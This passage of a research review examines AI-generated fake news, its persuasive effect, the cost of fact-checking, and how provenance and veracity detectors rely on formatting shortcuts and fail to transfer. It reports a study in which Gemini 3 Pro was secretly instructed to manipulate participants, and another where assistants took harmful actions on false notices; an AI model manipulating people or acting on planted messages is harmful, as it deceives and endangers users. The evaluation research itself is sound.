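The success rate is the share of attempts that produced an output in the required format. The ratings are rescaled so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1. Suppose that a model receives 100 requests, refuses 20 and writes a correctly formatted article for the other 80. If the refusals are also in the wrong format, both rates are 0.8. Suppose too that the articles' average ratings on the five dimensions are 5, 3, 4, 4 and 3. These become 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, with an average of 0.7. The score is

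0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.448.

The 20 refusals lower this score twice. If they counted only once, it would be 0.56. The published results seem to include the same double counting. When the researchers directly asked DeepSeek V4 Pro to invent articles, both of its rates were 78.3%, presumably because the same 13 of 60 attempts failed on both measures. Its score was 0.439, but would have been 0.561 if each failure had counted once.

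The average also treats the five dimensions as interchangeable. An article that a fact-checker could disprove in under a minute would still average 0.8 if it got the highest rating on the other four dimensions. That may be reasonable for measuring how much attention an article attracts, but not for measuring how long it takes to check. Huang and colleagues partly address this by calculating the score for all 31 possible combinations of the dimensions. No method of requesting articles came first on every dimension. One method produced the invented articles that looked slowest to check, but because the models often refused, its overall score was only 0.277, compared with the highest score of 0.690 for invented articles.

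To test the ratings, two of the researchers independently rated 100 of the articles. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is

1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance agreement. By convention, 0.8 is reliable and 0.667 is enough for tentative conclusions. The researchers used half of the articles to adjust GPT-5.2's instructions and the other half to test it. GPT-5.2's agreement with the human raters was at least 0.667 on every dimension and above 0.8 on source credibility. Two other models, whose instructions were adjusted less, agreed somewhat less with the raters.

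This shows that GPT-5.2 could apply the scale much as its creators did, but not that the scale predicts a fact-checker's workload. The human raters could not look anything up, so they judged how hard an article seemed to check. There is some evidence that this was a fair guide to the actual difficulty. Huang and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 check the articles with a web search. Where the average rating for difficulty of checking was higher, the model more often found too little evidence to settle a claim.

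The checks also showed that an invented article can look credible at first because most of the institutions it names are real. Depending on the model, between 52% and about 90% of the institutions existed, compared with 5% to 36% of the people. Nearly all the contact details were false. A fact-checker who tried to contact the quoted experts would often discover that they did not exist, even if the article's main claim was hard to disprove.

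### Why checking cost more than writing

An article cost an average of 1.45 US cents to generate and 17.86 cents to check, about 12 times as much. For individual models, the ratio ranged from 3.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 169 for Grok 4.1 Fast, mostly because generation prices differed. Generating an article cost 4.34 cents with Gemini and 0.13 cents with Grok, while the cost of checking varied only between about 15 and 22 cents. About two-thirds of the checking cost was for web searches, which the researchers priced at 2.5 cents each.

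These figures compare the cost of generating an article by machine with the cost of checking it by machine. The gap would be much larger if a person did the checking, since 18 cents would pay for about 20 seconds of a fact-checker's time at $30 an hour. The figures also leave out the cost of failed attempts to generate an article. If a model refused half of the requests and refusals cost the same as articles, each usable article would cost twice as much.

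The ratio also depends on somebody checking every article separately. If a campaign published 1,000 versions of one false claim at 1.45 cents each, it would spend $14.50. A fact-checker who recognised them as the same claim could deal with them all in one check, for about 18 cents. The campaign would then have spent about 80 times as much as the fact-checker. Finding all the versions would take work, and each might contain other false details, but an article that nobody reads may not need checking. The ratio is a reasonable comparison of the cost of writing and checking one article, but it doesn't measure the burden of a whole campaign.

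### From a convincing text to a real effect

None of the tests so far followed people after the study or observed them in ordinary life. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) came closer by measuring actions as well as opinions. Researchers at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to steer them towards one side of a policy question, one of two investments or one of two food supplements. Others read cards that favoured one side. The researchers then gave both groups a chance to act on their views, for example by signing a petition or donating part of a bonus of about $3.

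On policy questions, participants who had talked to the model were more likely than the card readers to move towards the view it promoted and to offer to sign a petition, but they were not significantly more likely to donate. Results also differed by subject, and people in India usually responded differently from those in the UK and the US.

In the policy experiments, some participants talked to a version of the model explicitly instructed to manipulate them. About 30% of its replies contained manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt, compared with 9% for a version without those instructions. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded people. Counting manipulative passages in a text is therefore a poor way to measure its effect. The study used conversations, so its results may not apply to articles. The charities and petitions were also not real,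 although participants believed they were.

None of these studies tested distribution, because the researchers supplied the readers. In Goldstein and colleagues' survey, GPT-3's articles raised agreement by 19 percentage points among people recruited to read them. If a campaign put a similar article in front of 100,000 people and 1% read it, an equally strong effect would lead only about 190 more people to agree with the claim, or 0.19% of the 100,000. Getting people to read may therefore be harder than writing something persuasive. In 2021, CSET similarly recommended that defenders concentrate on fake accounts and other means of spreading messages rather than on who or what wrote them.

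A real campaign could be more or less effective than a single article in a survey. Goldstein and colleagues think their results may understate the danger, because a propagandist could use a model to present one claim in many different articles. But people outside a study also come across corrections and opposing views. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) points to evidence that people respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones, which may help explain why mass persuasion is so difficult. Publishing many versions of a weak argument might therefore achieve little.

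Trust is also difficult to reproduce in a survey. A reader may believe a claim because a friend shared it or reject it because of the website it appeared on. Most of these studies remove such cues to isolate the text, which helps in comparing two articles but makes it harder to predict how either would do in public. An article that strangers find unconvincing might succeed in a group that already trusts the person who posted it.

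Researchers can't fill these gaps by releasing false articles and observing the effects, because that could cause the harm they want to prevent. Goldstein and colleagues told their respondents afterwards that they had read propaganda, and Akbulut and colleagues used small sums of money and fictional supplements to avoid real harm. Longer studies could test whether a change of opinion lasts, but researchers would have to leave participants uncorrected in the meantime. *Generative propaganda* makes its test more realistic at less risk by using articles that a real campaign published before and after it adopted AI, but its readers still saw them in a survey.

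## High scores that come from formatting and source

A shortcut can be stylistic, as it was for Su and colleagues' detectors, or as simple as the missing pictures in the Penn State competition. An even cruder one works in one collection of scientific abstracts, where a program can tell human from machine writing with 99% accuracy by checking for two spaces in a row.

Shortcuts like this come from the way researchers assemble a dataset. They usually copy human texts from websites or convert them from document files, but get machine texts directly from a model. The human texts therefore keep traces of their source, such as line breaks, photo credits or the name of a news agency, while the machine texts are clean blocks of prose. The test texts normally come from the same dataset, so a classifier that learns these differences in training gets a higher test score.

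*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026) describes how source, genre and formatting can each act as a proxy for authorship. In Kirichenko's own collection of 1,882 Russian texts, a program given only each text's source separated human from machine writing with a median AUC of 1.0. How the data is prepared can also affect the result. In one example, removing emphasis markers left every word in place but changed which lines the software treated as headings, and the verdict switched from machine to human.

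### A classifier that reads no words

*Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Voznyuk and Grabovoy, 2026) examines how far such features could explain the high scores in provenance detection. It covers ten sets of English texts from six published resources. All the texts are scientific (abstracts, paper introductions and peer reviews), so the results do not directly apply to news.

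The researchers described each text with 27 numbers, including its length, its average word length and how often it used commas, digits, capital letters and line breaks. None of the numbers recorded which words the text contained. They trained a logistic regression on these numbers, a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. They call this classifier a surface probe. If it scores well, a detector could score well on the same texts without using their words.

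The probe's macro-F1 ranged from 0.833 to 0.997. The table shows seven of the ten sets. Three contain abstracts from arXiv, a website where scientists post papers. These three come from a collection called M4 and two detection competitions that built on it, SemEval-2024 and COLING-2025. The last column gives the AUC from four formatting features alone: line breaks, repeated spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes.

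| Texts | Probe, original text | Probe, uniform formatting | Four formatting features (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2024, arXiv abstracts | 0.997 | 0.729 | 0.997 |
| M4, arXiv abstracts | 0.995 | 0.746 | 0.996 |
| COLING-2025, arXiv abstracts | 0.951 | 0.752 | 0.943 |
| M4, peer reviews | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.822 |
| GPABench2, computer science abstracts | 0.940 | 0.938 | 0.547 |
| IDMGSP, introductions | 0.907 | 0.888 | 0.785 |
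| CHEAT, computer science abstracts | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.519 |

The human abstracts from arXiv kept the line breaks of their source files, with lines typically 76 characters long. The machine abstracts mostly had much longer lines. In the SemEval-2024 set, every human abstract also contained a double space, compared with 2% of the machine ones. With equal numbers of each, the rule "a double space means a human wrote it" would therefore classify 99% of the abstracts correctly. Double spaces no longer separated the two classes in the COLING-2025 set, but 91% of its human abstracts still contained line breaks, compared with 26% of the machine ones.

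In the other sets, formatting explained little of the probe's score, though length helped in some. In M4, for example, the median human peer review was about twice as long as the median machine-written one.

Some detectors cannot use line breaks because they discard them when they split a text into tokens. RoBERTa keeps line breaks, and it scored at least 0.995 on all three arXiv sets after training on each. DeBERTa, a related model that discards them, scored between 0.69 and 0.77. Ranking detectors on these abstracts would therefore put RoBERTa far ahead for a reason that has little to do with its ability to recognise machine writing.

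### Changing the format but not the words

The surface probe can reveal a shortcut in a dataset, but not whether a particular detector uses it. To test detectors, Voznyuk and Grabovoy made format counterfactuals, copies of a text with the same words but different formatting. They measured the line lengths, double spaces, quotation marks and dashes of the human texts in each set and gave the machine texts the same formatting. A program confirmed that every letter and digit had stayed the same.

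Some detectors might change their verdict after any small edit, so the researchers also made a placebo version of each machine text, with formatting typical of the machine texts in that set. Their Artifact Reliance Score looks only at machine texts that the detector had correctly flagged:

score = share relabelled "human" with human formatting − share relabelled "human" with machine formatting.

Suppose a detector correctly flags 200 of 500 machine-written abstracts. It relabels 90 of these as human when they have human formatting, and 10 when they have machine formatting, which serves as the placebo. The score is 90/200 − 10/200 = 0.40, so the share of correct verdicts reversed is 40 percentage points higher with human formatting than with the placebo.

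This score can exaggerate the problem because a weak detector may catch mainly the texts whose formatting looks most machine-like, and those texts change most when the researchers reformat them. Voznyuk and Grabovoy therefore prefer a second measure that covers all 500 texts. They take the average fall in the detector's score for how likely a text is to be machine-written and again subtract the fall with the placebo. If human formatting lowers the average score from 0.50 to 0.28 and machine formatting, the placebo, lowers it to 0.47, the measure is 0.22 − 0.03 = 0.19.

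The researchers tested three publicly available detectors that had not been trained on any of the ten sets. One came from the creators of HC3, a collection for comparing human and ChatGPT writing. OpenAI developed another to recognise GPT-2's output. The third, RADAR, dates from 2023 and is unrelated to Ma and colleagues' system of the same name. The table gives averages over the three sets of arXiv abstracts.

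| Detector | Machine texts caught | Artifact Reliance Score | Net fall in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 detector | 38% | 0.485 | 0.225 |
| GPT-2 detector | 44% | 0.307 | 0.132 |
| RADAR | 27% | 0.115 | −0.004 |

Reformatting reversed almost half of the HC3 detector's correct verdicts. The share reversed ranged from 42% to 58%, depending on the set. The 20–27% range in the paper's abstract refers to the fall in average score.

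The strongest evidence that formatting caused these changes comes from IDMGSP, where 24% of the machine-written introductions contain line breaks and none of the human-written ones do, the reverse of the usual pattern. If the HC3 detector treats line breaks as a human trait, machine formatting should mislead it more than human formatting does. As expected, machine formatting reversed 41.8% of the detector's correct verdicts, compared with 7.9% for human formatting.

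When the researchers gave human texts machine formatting, no detector changed more than 2% of its correct verdicts. On these texts, formatting could hide machine authorship, but it rarely caused detectors to mislabel human writing as machine-written.

### What uniform formatting changed

Researchers can remove this shortcut by normalising the text before training. Voznyuk and Grabovoy replaced line breaks and repeated spaces with single spaces, and curly quotation marks and long dashes with plain ones. They trained RoBERTa on each of the ten sets, with and without this step, and tested it on the other nine.

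Without normalisation, the versions trained on arXiv abstracts had a macro-F1 of 0.333 on each of four sets with little or no formatting difference. A program that gives every text the same label gets this score on a balanced test, because its F1 is two-thirds for that label and zero for the other. RoBERTa had apparently learned to detect line breaks and little else. Normalising the training texts raised the average to 0.652, which is still poor.

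Across all ten sets, normalisation helped much less. The gap between RoBERTa's scores on familiar and unfamiliar sets narrowed from 0.32 to 0.22, but mostly because normalisation lowered the inflated score on familiar sets from 0.981 to 0.907. The score on unfamiliar sets rose only from 0.662 to 0.692.

### The "Fake and Real News" corpus

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) is a similar audit of a news dataset, "Fake and Real News", which is one of the most popular public datasets for training veracity detectors. Its articles were written by people and date from 2015 to 2018, before GPT-2. The dataset contains 21,417 real articles, all from Reuters, and 23,481 fake ones from outlets that fact-checking organisations had flagged. Researchers often report accuracies above 99% on it.

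Each article has a subject label. Real articles have the label "politicsNews" or "worldnews", and fake ones have one of six others. A classifier that used only this label achieved an F1 of 1.000.

The text itself also revealed the source. The name Reuters appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Many articles were also duplicates, and in an ordinary random split, 19% of the test articles appeared word for word in the training set. Yet when Verma removed the duplicates and the agency's name, the F1 of a simple word-based classifier fell only from 0.994 to 0.981.

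The remaining difference was spread across the style of the articles. Strong signs of a real article included "said" and the names of weekdays, which are common in agency reports. Signs of a fake one included "video", "featured image" and "Getty Images", which come from the way websites publish their stories. After Verma deleted the 1,000 most informative words, the classifier still reached 0.926. With only 543 training articles, it reached 0.933. Removing a few telltale words would therefore not have made the dataset a test of whether articles were true.

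Verma then trained two classifiers, a word-based one and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), on some subjects and tested them on others, such as world news. In the new test set, 12% of the articles were fake, compared with 46% in the original. The lower share alone reduces F1, so the table also shows the results after restoring the original share.

| Test articles | Word-based classifier (F1) | DistilBERT (F1) |
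|---|---|---|
| Random selection, 46% fake | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| New subjects, adjusted to 46% fake | 0.943 | 0.689 |
| New subjects, 12% fake | 0.807 | 0.259 |

The more powerful model did better on the subjects it had trained on and much worse on new ones. It flagged about 8,800 of the 11,024 articles on new subjects as fake, although only about 1,300 were. It had earlier scored 0.9995 on held-out articles about the training subjects, so the usual check did not reveal the problem. Dividing the articles by date instead of subject barely affected either classifier, probably because the publishers' styles had not changed much.

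Finally, Verma tested classifiers trained on the whole corpus on LIAR, a set of 1,267 short political statements with verdicts from PolitiFact. Their AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57, close to guessing. All were less accurate than calling every statement true, which would have been right 56% of the time. Some of the failure may be due to the change in format, since the statements average 18 words and the training articles about 400. But a classifier that had learned much about truth should still have done better.

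### Generated fake news without an audit

Nobody appears to have published a comparable audit of a generated fake-news dataset, so it is unknown how well a surface probe would do on the ones researchers use to test detectors. The risk that detectors score well because of formatting or source is obvious wherever the true articles come from news sites and the false ones directly from a model.

*Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests how readily veracity detectors pick up shortcuts. It uses 16 datasets, two of which the researchers made by turning questions and answers into statements and distorting some of the answers. They arranged the training examples so that, for example, false items were mostly negative in tone and true ones mostly positive, then reversed the pattern in the test. On one of the two sets with distorted answers, DeBERTa's accuracy was 30%, compared with 90%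 after training on a random selection of the same size. On the other, the figures were 11.5% and 50%.

In another test, a small Llama model reworded both true and false items in simple or complex language. BERT's average accuracy over the 16 datasets fell from 78% to 7%. To be wrong that often, BERT must have been relying on the wording almost every time. Chat models that classified the items without any training were hardly affected, presumably because they had no examples to learn the shortcut from, but their accuracy was only 54% to 59% before the rewording.

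These experiments show what detectors do when a shortcut is available, but Wan and colleagues created the imbalance on purpose, so we can't tell from them how strong the shortcuts are in the original datasets. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024) comes closer to an audit of existing data, flagging six datasets of claims and six of longer texts in which certain words predict the label too well. It does not specifically test machine-written news for differences in formatting.

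The creators of generated datasets take some precautions. For *MegaFake* (2024), models wrote both the false and the legitimate news, so machine style alone does not reveal the label. Wang and colleagues searched MANYFAKE for passages with strong traces of the model. But MANYFAKE lacks true articles, and copying them from newspaper websites would introduce the differences in formatting and source that make other datasets too easy.

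Altering facts in real articles may leave fewer stylistic clues. Sittar and colleagues found that content features were better than stylistic features for detecting their altered articles, but the detectors did not generalize well to real-world false news.

*Dissertation Submitted* (Loth, 2026) announces a more general remedy, a reusable sequence of checks for building and evaluating detection benchmarks. The checks are part of a dissertation that Loth, one of the researchers behind JudgeGPT, submitted in September 2026. Loth reasons that a detector with a high score on one collection may only have learned to separate that collection from others, without recognising machine authorship in general. The announcement does not list the checks, so they cannot yet be compared with those that Voznyuk and Grabovoy or Verma recommend.

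### Signals that do come from the author

Provenance detectors can recognise more than formatting. In GPABench2 and CHEAT, human and machine abstracts had nearly the same formatting, but a classifier based on word frequencies still scored at least 0.99. Voznyuk and Grabovoy regard this as a real difference in style. The lack of unlikely words in Grover's articles was also a real trace of the generator.

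RADAR shows that a detector need not depend on formatting. Its developers trained it against a program that paraphrased machine-written text. Its near-zero result on arXiv abstracts is weak evidence, because it caught only 27% of them and its score had little room to fall. The better evidence comes from M4's peer reviews. RADAR caught 98% of the machine-written reviews, and giving them human formatting reversed none of those verdicts, although formatting alone could have separated the classes fairly well. The adversarial training may explain this, but the three detectors differ in other ways too.

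Tests of newer chat models give stronger evidence of a real difference between human and machine-written text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, models judged texts without training examples, so they could not learn a dataset's quirks from one half and use them to classify the other. Gemini 4 Carbon still caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human ones.

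The researchers also tested whether models take an old date as a sign of a human author, which is an obvious shortcut. They changed every year in 190 documents to 2026. Three of the strongest models changed at most four of their 190 verdicts on who wrote the prose, no more than when they judged the same text twice. The same was true of their verdicts on who had the ideas, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed 30 of those. The test covers only one kind of shortcut, but few benchmark papers include such a test.

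Real differences in style can also depend on the circumstances of writing. Kirichenko gave the same models the same tasks in different wordings and scored the results with four measures of how machine-like a text is. Changing the wording moved three scores in one direction and the fourth in the other. A strict template or house style may likewise make a person's writing look more like a machine's.

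Su and colleagues' detectors, which were meant to judge truth, used signs of authorship as a shortcut. This can happen even when those signs are real.

### Cheap checks to look for in a benchmark paper

Most of the useful checks take minutes on an ordinary computer. Verma's 20 tests of word-based classifiers took about 12 minutes in total. A reader can look for the following:

- The paper says where both kinds of text came from and whether the researchers cleaned them in the same way. Line breaks, datelines, photo credits and disclaimers should not appear mainly in one class.
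- It reports the score of a program that cannot read the text and has only its formatting, length or accompanying information, such as a subject label. If this program does almost as well as the detectors, their high scores mean little.
- It reports a score after training on only 1% or 2% of the data. A nearly perfect result suggests an easy difference between the classes.
- It counts duplicates across the training and test sets. These don't always inflate the results. M4 stores each human arXiv abstract about five times, but keeping the copies together on one side of the split hardly changed the scores.
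- It tests detectors on topics or publishers that were not in the training data. For generated texts, the instructions to the model should differ too. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a benchmark of Kazakh texts, uses separate templates for training and testing so that a detector cannot learn to recognise a template.
- If the benchmark is about truth, it includes true machine-written articles and false human-written ones.

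Across Voznyuk and Grabovoy's ten sets, the HC3 detector tended to rely more on formatting where the surface probe scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But the probe's score did not predict how much accuracy detectors lost when they moved from one set to another, so a detector trained on a benchmark without obvious formatting shortcuts can still fail elsewhere.

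## Whether results carry over from one dataset to another

Transfer is how well a result obtained on one dataset holds on other material. A detector may face four kinds of change:

- The texts come from a generator that supplied none of its training data.
- The texts cover another topic, come from another source or have another format, such as short posts instead of articles.
- People wrote the falsehoods, although the detector trained on generated ones.
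- The claims are newer than the detector's training data.

A detector can handle one of these changes and fail at another, but most experiments make several at once. For example, the "Fake and Real News" classifiers failed on LIAR, but nobody can tell whether new topics, shorter texts or different labels contributed most.

### New generators

Da Silva Gameiro, Kucharavy and Dolamic (2024), in *LLM Detectors Still Fall Short of Real World*, changed the generator and kept nearly everything else the same. They imagined an attacker who uses a small, freely available model to spread short news-like posts on social media. To imitate such posts, they had models continue the opening words of CNN articles, then cut the generated texts and the original articles to 500 characters so that the two could not be told apart by length.

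The researchers trained provenance detectors on text from three small models (Phi-2, Gemma and Mistral) and also tested them on text from three chat models not used in training. They set each detector's threshold so that it would wrongly flag about 5% of human-written CNN texts.

Detectors trained on one model's text usually did about as well on another's. Text from a chat model called Zephyr was among the hardest to detect, but the best detector, which was based on a relative of BERT called Electra, still caught 93% of it after training only on Mistral's text. It caught 95% after training on text from all three models. Of two ready-made detectors, GPTZero, a commercial product, caught 88%, and Fast-DetectGPT, a faster relative of DetectGPT, caught 86%. OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector caught 57%.

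Zephyr is a retrained version of Mistral, so moving from Mistral to Zephyr was a small change. Changing how Zephyr generated its text sometimes affected detection more than changing the model did, so an old model used differently can count as a new generator. In the worst case, such a change cut Fast-DetectGPT's recall from 86% to 24%.

Detection results may also fail to carry over from a model to a fine-tuned version of it. In *When Detection Fails*, a RoBERTa classifier trained on tweets from ordinary chat models detected similar tweets with up to 99% accuracy. It was much less accurate on tweets from versions of the same models fine-tuned on real tweets, even when it had trained on those versions' output. Ready-made detectors, which had not trained on such examples, did especially badly on these tweets. Giving the defender access to a closely related fine-tuned model did not solve the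 problem.

A possible reason is that fine-tuning removed most of the differences in emoji use and length that a detector could have relied on. The researchers compared generated tweets with human ones on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 would mean that every generated tweet had more of a feature than every human one. The ordinary GPT-4o scored 0.92 for emojis and 0.60 for length, while the fine-tuned version scored 0.05 and 0.08. People were not a reliable substitute for detectors, since they labelled only 54% of tweets correctly in a test with the fine-tuned model.

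Newer chat models are much better at detecting text from unfamiliar generators. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models from 2023 to 2026 write 1,000 texts each. Every model then judged all 15,000 texts, along with 1,000 written by people. The two oldest models averaged 52.0% accuracy, and the eight from 2026 averaged 93.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 99.2%.

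Accuracy depended less on the generator than on the detector. Averaged over all 15 detectors, it ranged from 72.8% on text from Claude Opus 4.7 to 80% on text from Llama 3.3, and newer generators were generally harder to detect. Contrary to what Grover's creators had suggested in 2019, models were not consistently better at detecting their own text. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lowest accuracy, 94.2%, was on text it had generated itself.

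These results may be better than a platform could expect. The texts were mostly 150 to 300 words long, whereas a 500-character text has only about 80 words. Every test used the same 1,000 human texts, so the study did not measure how often the models would wrongly flag human writing from elsewhere. Those texts came from a public collection, so the newest models may have trained on some of them.

### New sources, topics and formats

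Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues tested this by running the detectors on 10,000 human-written BBC articles, using the thresholds they had chosen for CNN. The table shows how often each detector wrongly flagged these articles as machine-written.

| Detector | CNN | BBC |
|---|---|---|
| Electra, trained on Mistral's text | 4% | 32% |
| Electra, trained on the mixture | 6% | 40% |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 19% | 24% |
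| GPTZero | 7% | 10% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 5% | 5% |

The detector that had caught the most text from Zephyr also made the most mistakes here. Both versions of Electra had been trained with CNN articles as their only human writing, and they seem to have classified much other journalism as machine-written. Fast-DetectGPT had no such training and was unaffected.

The researchers think the two sets differed mainly in British or American spelling and usage. House style could also explain the problem, as could the way people prepared the two collections, since formatting can strongly affect detectors. Testing new generators with the old human texts would not have revealed the problem. GPTZero's figures also depend on the threshold the researchers chose. At its own, more cautious threshold, GPTZero wrongly flagged less than 0.3% of both sets.

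Even scores on a large benchmark did not predict these results. On RAID, a public test of provenance detectors, OpenAI's GPT-2 detector and Fast-DetectGPT each detected 99% of news text from a chat version of Mistral. On the short posts by Zephyr, the GPT-2 detector detected 57% and Fast-DetectGPT 86%.

Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, found a similar loss with answers to questions. One of their two datasets pairs human answers on several subjects, including finance and medicine, with answers by ChatGPT. The other pairs explanations from Reddit with answers by Mistral. The fine-tuned detectors had an AUC of at least 0.994 on the dataset they had trained on, and all did worse on the other. Length was not the reason, because the researchers had matched the human and machine answers to within 20% of each other's word count. But the datasets differ in generator, subjects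 and style, so the comparison does not separate the effects of these differences.

In *Latent Fact-Checking*, Barcelos, Parraga and colleagues (2026) studied veracity detection using only claims that fact-checkers had investigated, to exclude the influence of a text generator. They gave a language model each claim twice, followed once by the answer "true" and once by "false", and recorded how its internal activity differed. They used the average difference to classify other claims.

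Accuracy typically fell by 5% to 10% of its original value when the researchers derived this difference from LIAR and applied it to FACTors, a much broader collection of fact-checked claims, or did the reverse. A detector with 75% accuracy would drop to about 70%. Differences derived from a third collection, AVeriTeC, transferred less well, with losses of up to 20% on FACTors. AVeriTeC's verdicts depend on evidence from the web, so the wording of a claim may reveal less about its label. Each test had only 100 claims, too few to measure a 5% loss reliably for any one model, but the researchers found roughly the same pattern across 11 models.

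### Text with pictures

Sharma and Patil (2026), in *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?*, measured much larger losses for detectors that use both text and pictures. They combined five programs that turn pictures into numbers, five that do the same for text, three ways of merging the results and three simple classifiers, and trained the resulting 225 detectors separately on each of three datasets. The datasets were MMFakeBench, which has misinformation from mixed sources; MiRAGeNews, which has AI-generated news; and VLDBench, which pairs articles with images.

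The main measure was macro-precision, the average of the precision for the two labels. Random guessing scores about 50%, however many of the items are false. The table shows the average across all the detectors. The figures on the diagonal come from held-out items in the dataset used for training.

| Trained on | Tested on MMFakeBench | Tested on MiRAGeNews | Tested on VLDBench |
|---|---|---|---|
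| MMFakeBench | 73.2% | 63.3% | 54.5% |
| MiRAGeNews | 62.6% | 88.3% | 49.3% |
| VLDBench | 52.6% | 52.0% | 62.8% |

Detectors trained on one dataset and tested on another always scored lower than detectors trained on the second dataset, by 8.3 to 36.3 percentage points. The gap was smallest for detectors trained on MMFakeBench and tested on VLDBench, mainly because VLDBench was hard even for detectors trained on it, so the small gap is weak evidence that results carry over. Detectors trained on MiRAGeNews had the highest score on their own dataset but also the lowest score on another dataset, where they did no better than guessing.

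Results may carry over poorly partly because the datasets' labels mean different things. A detector trained on MiRAGeNews could learn to recognise AI-generated pictures, which would not help it identify a false article with a genuine photograph. Detectors did depend heavily on pictures in MiRAGeNews, where removing the picture lowered their scores by 21.7 points and removing the text lowered them by 6.5. On VLDBench, the drops were 9.0 points without the picture and 1.4 without the text.

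Sharma and Patil trained only the final classifiers and left the programs that process text and pictures unchanged. They also limited the text to 64 tokens, which covers only the first few sentences of an article. Training the whole system on full articles might improve results, though it would also give the system more opportunity to learn the peculiarities of its training set.

### From generated to human-written falsehoods

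Many researchers hope to use generated articles to train detectors that catch falsehoods written by people. The best case for this comes from *Faking Fake News for Real Fake News Detection* (Huang and McKeown, 2022), which began with a study of about 40 false articles from untrustworthy websites. More than half mixed false claims with accurate ones, and about a third used propaganda techniques. Most earlier generated articles were almost entirely false and made no deliberate use of propaganda.

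The PropaNews dataset contains 2,256 articles, half of them real. To make the other half, researchers took real news articles and had a model replace one important sentence in each with a false one. They added an invented statement by an authority to some articles and emotionally loaded words to others. Paid workers then looked for evidence about each new passage, and the researchers kept only the passages the workers judged inaccurate.

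They trained two detectors on PropaNews and on data from earlier generation methods, each built from the same real articles. They then tested the detectors on two sets of articles written by people. The PolitiFact set had 369 false and 517 real articles, and the Snopes set had 280 false and 430 real ones. The table gives the AUC.

| Detector and test set | Best earlier generated data | PropaNews without propaganda | PropaNews |
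|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, PolitiFact | 0.577 | 0.618 | 0.653 |
| Grover, PolitiFact | 0.528 | 0.528 | 0.604 |
| RoBERTa, Snopes | 0.484 | 0.528 | 0.530 |
| Grover, Snopes | 0.505 | 0.509 | 0.541 |

PropaNews gave better results in all four comparisons, with gains of 0.036 to 0.077. This is good evidence that how researchers generate articles affects what a detector learns about human-written ones. Imitating real falsehoods more closely helped, although the contribution of propaganda varied from all of Grover's gain on PolitiFact to almost none of RoBERTa's on Snopes.

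Checking the labels also helped. RoBERTa had an AUC of 0.653 on PolitiFact when trained on articles that workers had checked, and 0.604 when trained on similar articles that they had not.

The detectors were still weak, and on Snopes both were close to guessing. Results also varied between training runs. Adding more generated articles stopped improving RoBERTa's results on PolitiFact once the training set was five times its original size, and RoBERTa still did worse than after training on the human-written articles from Snopes. Generated articles were therefore useful when real examples were scarce, but less effective than real ones.

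Newer evidence comes from a different task. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied AI assistants that can act on the messages they receive, for example by making a payment or changing a calendar. They trained two small models to refuse 249 generated false notices and act on 249 genuine ones, then tested the models on 204 attacks adapted from fraudulent text messages and fact-checked claims.

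| Model | Untrained | Trained on genuine notices only | Trained on false and genuine notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 97% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 99% | 16% |

The percentages are the share of attacks in which the model took the harmful action. Training on generated notices clearly carried over to real attacks, but part of the protection depended on the test requiring models to rate each message's credibility before acting. Without that step, the figures in the last column rose to 71% and 44%, and Llama's result varied greatly between training runs. Gemma also became less useful, carrying out 84% of genuine requests instead of 99%.

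These models learned when to refuse an action and were trained and tested with the same tools, so the experiment doesn't show that they became better at judging news. A model's judgement about credibility may not affect what it does. In another part of the study, five models without this training acted on between 27% and 99% of the false notices they had rated untrustworthy.

### From old claims to new ones

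A model trained on a fact-check of a claim can label that claim correctly by reproducing the verdict. Suppose a test has 100 claims, half of them true, and a model has memorized the verdicts on 60. If it labels the other 40 at random, it will get about 20 of those right, for a total of about 80, even with no skill at detecting falsehoods. On 100 new claims, it would get only about 50 right.

Models also lack facts about recent events. Huang and McKeown found that RoBERTa, whose training data ended before 2019, caught 69.0% of false articles published before that year but only 51.9% of later ones. They attributed about 48% of the misses to a lack of recent information, such as information about COVID-19. As is usual in such comparisons, the topics changed along with the dates, which could also explain part of the drop. GPT-4o scored much lower on recent NBC News stories than on older collections,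 which is also consistent with a lack of recent information.

*Beyond Belief* has the most detailed comparison of old and new material. For the old material, Kanaan and colleagues collected 490 false claims from the archives of PolitiFact, Snopes and FactCheck.org, and 466 credible news items from the Associated Press and NPR. For the new material, they instructed four models to write misleading stories about elections, public services, health, finance and education. The stories concerned events too recent to be in the tested models' training data. GPT-4o mini then screened the 10,794 stories and kept the 8,201 it rated as credible and likely to spread.

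The tested models rated each item's credibility from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher they rated genuine information, on average, than the archived false claims or the generated stories.

| Model | Archived false claims | Generated stories |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.18 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.09 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.43 | Not tested |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Not tested | 0.62 |

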